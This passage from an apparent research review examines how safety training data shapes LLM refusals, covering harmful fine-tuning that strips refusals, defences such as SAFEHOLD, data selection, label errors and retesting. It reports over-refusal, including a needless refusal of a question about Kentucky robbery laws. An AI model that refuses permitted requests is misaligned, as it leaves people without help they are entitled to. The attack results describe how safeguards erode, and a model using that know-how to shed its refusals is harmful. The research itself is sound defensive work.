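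*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. It compares two models that learned to write reflections on the safety of their own text, the first only after pretraining and the second both during and after it. Both kept the behaviour under harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the first model quickly lost it, while the second retained it better. The second model also caught a larger share of unsafe responses, by more than 10 percentage points.

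The pretrained models differed from the others in when they were trained on safety data and how varied its contexts were, as well as in how much of it there was. The results therefore give some support to the idea that more safety data produces more durable safety, but they don't show that 30,000 demonstrations added after pretraining would have a similar effect to safety data spread through a pretraining corpus.

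### Training settings and unreliable measurements

Some of the apparent fragility may come from how researchers fine-tune and test their models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca or Dolly, repeating every run with five random seeds, and produced 150 checkpoints (saved versions of a model). In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly answered 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a gap large enough to reverse many comparisons between single runs.

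Noise can't account for all of the loss, because harmful compliance rose substantially in all of these comparisons. The rise was much smaller when Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. The damage therefore depended largely on how new the training text was to the model, not just on updating its weights.

In a follow-up from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found less lasting damage. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and science questions. Safety usually worsened during the first two epochs and then improved, so testing only after the first epoch would have overstated the lasting loss. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started,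 and only the smallest model became more harmful on average. Task accuracy was generally highest at the final epoch, so developers would probably choose that version.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models trained to answer with a single letter or word answered harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless responses unsafe, so damage to a model's general ability looked like damage to its safety.

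The durability of refusals also depends on the learning rate. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two defences based on adding safety data, one of them from Bianchi and colleagues, worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmfulness rose rapidly outside it. Two laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about the same safety set if they used different learning rates.

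### Eight examples in every update

SAFEHOLD, a defence by Tian and colleagues, suggests that how a developer uses safety examples may matter more than how many there are. It assumes that a company fine-tunes a model on data supplied by an untrusted customer. Before training, the company picks eight harmful requests and writes one refusal for all of them. Every update then minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{first}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{refusal}}$$

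The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L_first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and original models' predictions for the first token of the response to each of the eight requests. L_refusal is the usual loss on the whole refusal, which trains the model to finish refusing once it has started.

The researchers fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 600 updates, then tested the models on three sets of requests for harmful code. The table averages the results over the five models, with over-refusal measured on XSTest.

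| Version of the model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% | 4.3% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% |
| With LiSA, the best rival defence on harmful compliance | 47.4% | 10.8% |
| With SAFEHOLD | 23.1% | 2.7% |

Tian and colleagues used the same eight requests as safety examples but changed the loss. Harmful compliance was 71.9% with L_first alone, 43.3% with L_refusal alone and 23.1% with both. It was 61.7% when they kept L_first but trained only the first token of the refusal. Since the number of examples stayed the same, the training objective must explain these differences.

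The defence uses only eight safety examples, but the model processes all eight at every update, alongside just one example from the customer. This adds up to 4,800 exposures to safety examples over a full run, and must noticeably increase the compute needed for training. The defence needs no separate training stage and doesn't slow the finished model down.

The method is also sensitive to the weight on L_refusal. For DeepSeek-Coder, harmful compliance was 34.8% at a weight of 1.0, 69.7% at half that weight and 59.2% at double. The researchers compared these weights on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the published scores may be somewhat optimistic. The 59.0% over-refusal rate without a defence is also odd for models that answer nearly every harmful request. SAFEHOLD works only while the company controls the training, so it can't protect a model whose weights anyone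 can download.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

To test whether the number of safety examples affects how easily refusals can be undone, researchers would need to start with a model that has had no safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), researchers taught a model to follow instructions with 52,000 ordinary conversations, then added their own safety data, varying how similar it was to the later training tasks. Researchers could use the same procedure to compare sets of 300, 3,000 and 30,000 safety examples from one source while keeping the general data fixed.

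The three models would need to refuse equally often before any further training, preferably at a rate well below 100%, because a test of a few hundred requests can hardly distinguish a model that refuses with probability 99% from one that refuses with probability 99.99%. Those two models have log-odds of refusing of about 4.6 and 9.2. If later fine-tuning lowers both by 6, the first refuses 20% of harmful requests and the second 96%. The second model's refusals would seem more durable only because it started with higher log-odds. Stopping each safety run when the model refuses 90% of the requests in a large test would largely avoid this problem. The models should also have similar over-refusal rates, since one that refuses almost everything would need a larger change before it complied.

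Each model would then get the same fine-tuning, on 10 and 100 harmful examples and on ordinary instructions, at more than one learning rate. Repeating everything with five seeds would give a usable margin of error. If the nine-point range Fraser and colleagues found is typical, the standard deviation between seeds is about four points, and the difference between two five-seed averages has a margin of error of nearly six points.

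If small safety sets make refusals fragile, the model trained on 300 examples should lose its refusals first. If refusals are fragile for some other reason, all three models should lose them at about the same rate. If rebound is right, the model trained on 30,000 examples should lose them fastest. The closest published experiments cover only parts of this design. Ji and colleagues varied the number of examples but not from equal starting points, and they measured average harmfulness instead of refusals. The 2026 work on stock refusals varied the kind of response, and the 2024 survey compared only models with and without safety training.

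## What this means for choosing safety data

Until someone runs that experiment, developers can't count on a larger safety set to make refusals last. They can still decide which examples to use, how many, and how carefully to check them, based on how the data affects the model they are about to release. They also have to decide when to retest the model.

### Which examples to choose

A selection method is worth using only if it beats a random sample of the same size from the same source. Performing as well as the full dataset is weak evidence that a method works, because a random sample sometimes does that too, as Li and colleagues found with TRIDENT.

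Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, cut 40,000 WildJailbreak examples to 700 and report safety comparable to training on all of them. They selected the examples using a signal from inside the model, which they read with a probe:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here h is the model's internal vector at one token, and the probe's parameters, w and b, come from training on 256 examples. The training vectors came from the last token before the model's answer, with refusals as one class and ordinary answers as the other. The probe classified over 95% of new examples correctly.

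The researchers then applied the probe to every token of a reasoning model's chain of thought. In models with poor safety, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and fell sharply over the last few tokens, where fixed markers close the chain of thought. These models seemed to detect that the request was harmful and then answer it anyway. Switching off the attention heads that lowered the score most, about 3% of the total, brought harmful compliance below 10%, so the drop does seem to affect behaviour. The scores from earlier in the reasoning are less certain because the probe wasn't trained on tokens from that part.

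Yin and colleagues selected examples by subtracting each request's final score from its earlier high score. A request that goes from 0.9 to 0.2 gets 0.7, and one that stays at 0.9 gets zero. They trained on the 700 requests with the largest drops and compared the results with two other ways of cutting the dataset. The table gives harmful-compliance rates for two distilled DeepSeek models.

| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B |
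|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by a model judge | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by drop in refusal score | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples removed most of the harmful compliance, but the average rate across the four columns was still 5.0%, compared with 1.6% for all 40,000. The smaller set lowered scores on a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge by about one point, and the full set lowered them by about two.

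Yin and colleagues report no results for 700 randomly chosen examples, so it isn't clear how much the selection contributed. They trained for one epoch in batches of four, so the small set got 175 updates and the full set got 10,000. Perhaps any 175 updates on refusals would have done nearly as well. They also report no test of over-refusal.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, did compare their method with random sampling. The method, behaviour-aware sampling, picks examples by whether the response refuses as well as by topic. They started with the 2,483 examples in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. A classifier sorted these into four types, by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response refused it, and a language model assigned each to one or more categories of harm. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of a single type, refusals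 of harmful instructions reduced harmfulness most. The main version of the method therefore uses only such refusals and draws equally from every category.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. The table shows how often the model gave unsafe responses to SALAD-Bench's disguised requests. Each random result is an average over ten draws.

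| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 46.9% ± 1.6 |
| 100 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 31.4% ± 4.1 |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 20.4% ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 11.9% ± 1.5 |
| 500 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 7.8% ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.3% ± 0.7 |

Selection clearly helped with 100 or 150 examples, but its value is modest. Interpolating between the random results suggests that 150 selected examples did about as well as 205 random ones would have, which is roughly a quarter fewer. The reduction was similar at 100 and 250 examples. With 500, the gap between selected and random examples was less than one percentage point.

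In the abstract, the researchers claim a much larger effect, up to 41% less harmfulness from 0.05% more data. The 0.05% appears to be ten times too small. The 41% matches a fall in the average harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.39 after adding 100 examples, and 100 is 0.5% of 20,000. A share of 0.05% would be ten examples, fewer than the researchers tested. The conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025), repeats the figure. The 41% reduction is also relative to using no safety data, and it comes from a single run of one variant of the method. Adding 100 randomly chosen examples lowered the score to 1.84, a reduction of 22%.

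Over-refusal rose as Pham and colleagues added safety examples. They also prefer outright refusals, whereas Kim and Kim argue for request-specific explanations without a refusal statement. Both findings could be right, because Pham and colleagues compared response types on harmfulness and general helpfulness, not on over-refusal. A developer who wants to limit both harmful responses and over-refusal has more reason to follow Kim and Kim.

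| Selection method | Examples kept | Random sample of equal size? | Over-refusal measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in refusal score (Yin and colleagues) | 700 of 40,000 | No | No |
| Refusals spread over categories (Pham and colleagues) | 50 to 1,000 of 2,483 | Yes, ten draws | Yes |
| Coverage of safety features (Li and colleagues) | 1,200 of about 19,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Top grades from GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | 1,000 of 40,961 | Only from a different dataset | Yes |

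For a model that already has some safety training, the most promising approach is to favour requests it currently gets wrong. The refusal-drop method does this, as did Fang and colleagues when they rewrote flagged responses as refusals. Yin and colleagues didn't compare their selection with a random sample from the same dataset, but *DataRx* did, and its selection of badly handled requests performed far better. A model with no safety training gets nearly everything wrong, so this rule can't narrow the choice much, and it makes more sense to spread the examples over many kinds of harm and disguise. The advice to spread examples is partly inference, because the gains from coverage alone were small in Pham and colleagues' experiment and inconsistent in Li and colleagues'.

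Several experiments, including those by Li and colleagues and those in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, support the advice to include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

There is less evidence about selecting preference pairs. *DOG-DPO* (2026) reports that training on 11.6% of the pairs, chosen to avoid repeating preferences, was competitive with training on the full data on six safety benchmarks and recovered most of its safety gains. Because this is a share of a larger collection, it doesn't show that a few hundred pairs would be enough.

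The choice of general instruction data affects refusals too. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B chat model on 10% of a pool of about 300,000 examples. Compared with selecting examples at random, selecting them for quality raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9.6% to 14.4% and refusals of harmful requests from 81.2% to 85.1%. The quality filter had favoured responses containing refusal phrases, which were 1.47 times as common in its selection as in the whole pool. When the researchers penalised such imbalances during selection, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 10.5%, with almost no loss in task performance. A team that filters its general data should therefore count the refusals before and after filtering.

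### How many examples to use

The right number of safety examples depends on the model, the mixture and the tests, so a developer can't take it from published results. Bianchi and colleagues settled on 500 to 1,000 examples, while Jiang and colleagues saw gains on some tests when they used well over 20,000. A small team can find a number for its own model with a size sweep. The procedure below combines practices from several studies, but no one has tested it as a whole.

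The team starts with a fixed set of general instructions, say 2,000, and a fixed training recipe. It then adds 0, 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 safety examples, keeping the proportion of borderline prompts the same. Doubling the number of examples makes it easy to see where the effect levels off. Every run should use the same number of updates, because otherwise models given more safety examples would also train for longer. Zeng and colleagues also matched their training sets by tokens instead of examples, because longer responses give the model more text to learn from.

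At each size, the team measures harmful compliance on several hundred requests, including disguised ones, and over-refusal on several hundred borderline prompts. The prompts, judge and generation settings must stay the same throughout. Setting the temperature to zero removes one source of noise, the random sampling of the model's responses. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on one model at a temperature of 0.7, the scores varied enough to affect how a researcher might interpret them.

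Each size also needs several runs, with a different random seed and a different draw of safety examples each time. The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. If s is the standard deviation between runs and the team wants to measure the difference between two sizes to within δ percentage points, it needs about

$$k = 2\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs at each size. For a δ of 3 points, that means 4 runs if s is 2 points and 14 if s is 4. Five runs at one middle size would give a rough estimate of s before the team commits to the rest. Zeng and colleagues used three seeds and calculated their intervals by resampling them, but three values say little about how much a fourth would differ.

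The rule for stopping should not be "stop when the next size makes no significant difference". A noisy test would satisfy that rule almost immediately. It is better to decide in advance how large a gain would justify more examples, and to stop once the results rule out a gain that large:

$$(c_n - c_{2n}) + \sqrt{e_n^2 + e_{2n}^2} < \delta$$

Here c is the average harmful-compliance rate at each size, e is its 95% margin of error and δ is the smallest gain worth having. Pham and colleagues' results for random samples can serve as an example, if their margins are 95% intervals. Going from 250 to 500 examples lowered compliance by 5.7 points, give or take 2.3, so the team would continue. Going from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by 1.6 points, give or take 1.3, so the true gain could be as high as 2.9. A team with a δ of 3 would stop at 500, but with a δ of 2 it would have to test larger sets or do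 more runs.

The upper end of the interval for over-refusal has to stay below a separate limit. If over-refusal crosses that limit while harmful compliance is still falling, the experiments on content suggest changing the responses or adding borderline prompts before cutting the number of harmful requests. The team should then confirm its choice on prompts it didn't use in the sweep, since picking the best of several sizes makes that size look slightly better than it is.

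The training takes little compute. Fine-tuning on the 2,400 examples of LIS took Li and colleagues about one GPU-hour, compared with 289 for all of WildJailbreak. Six sizes with five runs each would therefore take roughly 30 GPU-hours on similar hardware, plus the time to generate and judge the responses.

All of these figures come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Microsoft researchers worked on behaviour-aware sampling and Tencent researchers on LIS, but neither group tested a leading commercial model. The closest thing to a sweep from a major developer is Meta's 2023 experiment with Llama 2, a model that is now long out of date. It is unclear whether any developer of a current frontier model has published a comparable sweep.

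### How carefully to check them

Ten wrong examples make up 3.3% of a set of 300 but only 0.03% of a set of 30,000. If nobody has read the examples, a set of 300 may contain more than ten errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in several existing language datasets are wrong, which would mean 18 to 63 errors in a set of 300. Those were not safety datasets, but when the developers of *Protect* (2025), a system that screens prompts and responses, audited public safety data by hand, they found that many labels were based on keywords and ignored the context.

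Two studies measured the effect of wrong safety labels by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the pairs. *CompassDPO* (2026) swapped up to 30% in a training set of about 30,000, and *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) swapped up to 40%. Ordinary DPO got much worse in both. But both used large sets with many errors, so they don't show what ten errors would do in a set of 300.

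The DPO loss gives a rough idea of how much swapped pairs affect training. Let z be the quantity inside σ, which grows as the model comes to prefer the safe responses. A correct pair pushes the weights in proportion to σ(−z), and a swapped pair pushes them the other way in proportion to σ(z). At the start, z is 0 and every pair pushes equally, so ten swapped pairs supply 3.3% of the total push. When z reaches 3, σ(−z) is 0.047 and σ(z) is 0.953. The ten swapped pairs now supply about 41% of the total, because the model has already learned from the correct ones.

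This matters less if the errors are scattered. If all 300 pairs affect the same general preference, the forces balance when z is about 3.4, where the model prefers the safe response with a probability of 97%. But if all ten errors are among the set's only twelve malware examples, the model may learn to prefer unsafe responses to malware requests. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who choose which labels to swap. It similarly reports that removing the most influential pairs helps most when the swaps are concentrated among them. Developers should therefore check for errors within each category as well as count them across the whole set.

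Some errors encourage over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues' dataset contains an instruction to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky. The response begins "No, robbery is illegal in Kentucky" and continues with advice about making an honest living. Pham and colleagues cite this response as a needless refusal. It remained in the dataset, which other researchers have reused many times.

A set of 300 examples is small enough for people to read in full. At two minutes an example, one person needs ten hours, whereas 40,000 examples would take more than 1,300. If the set contains 18 errors and a reader catches 80% of them, three or four remain. A second, equally careful reader working independently would reduce that to about one. A language model can help by flagging examples for closer inspection. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, when a model assigned a different label with over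 95% confidence, the human label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. None of these studies compares a safety set before and after two people review it in full, so the advice to do so is an inference.

### Who decides what the model refuses

The main objection to small handmade safety sets is that a few people's judgments can determine what a widely used model refuses. Si and colleagues, for example, curated their 200 safety examples themselves. Two readers won't catch an error that both consider correct. In a set of 300 examples covering 25 subjects, each subject gets about 12 examples, and one person's view of what is acceptable could decide most of them.

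People can reasonably disagree about many of these decisions. One instruction in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset asks for research on religions whose customs others consider intolerable. The classifier that Pham and colleagues used labeled it harmful, but a teacher of comparative religion might consider it an ordinary essay topic. Qi and colleagues list political campaigning as a harm because company policies prohibited it, but a campaign worker may not think it belongs on the same list as malware.

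The problem remains when a language model writes the examples. For the borderline half of LIS, Li and colleagues used one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rewrite the prompts, judge whether they were harmless and write the responses. If the 91% approval rate from the specialist's review holds for all 1,200 prompts, about 108 unsuitable ones remain after the model checked its own rewrites.

Supporters of small sets can reasonably reply that large sets have the same weakness and that it is harder to detect in them. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests in WildJailbreak, so the dataset's 262,000 examples may reflect one model's idea of harm as consistently as 300 examples reflect their writers' idea. Nobody can read all 262,000 to find out, but outsiders can read a published set of 300 in a day or two, object to particular examples and propose replacements.

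That is an advantage only if developers publish the set and let people with different backgrounds review it. Reviewers should label the same examples independently before discussing them, so that any disagreements are visible. Kim and Kim's human evaluation of over-refusal couldn't show disagreement between evaluators, because each one rated a separate group of 110 responses. If reviewers still disagree after discussion, the developer could leave the example out or write a response that helps with the acceptable part of the request. These suggestions are inference too. A useful experiment would have several groups each write 300 examples under the same instructions, then compare which requests the resulting models refuse.

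### When to test again

Developers should repeat both tests after every later round of fine-tuning, even when the new data is harmless. The experimental evidence is strong, because harmless data weakened refusals in several studies and made a model refuse more in another. Developers should test the version they will release rather than an earlier checkpoint, since safety can worsen and then recover during training.

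The best comparison is to run the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and count the responses that changed. Suppose that out of 500 harmful requests, the model now answers 20 that it used to refuse and refuses 5 that it used to answer. Its harmful-compliance rate has risen by 3 points. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(20 + 5)/500, or 2 points, so the rise is probably real. Testing each version on a separate sample of 500 requests would give a wider margin. The final test should use the temperature that users will get. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama models complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral models showed no clear difference.

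If harmful compliance has risen, a short round of safety training will often bring it back down. Between one and 50 examples were enough in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, so it is reasonable to start with about 50 in reserve, separate from the original safety set and the test prompts. The developer can train on ten, run both tests and use more only if necessary.

The reserve should probably include borderline prompts with helpful answers too, though this is an inference from experiments on initial safety training. Adding them takes little effort, and the second test will show whether the repair has made the model refuse too much.
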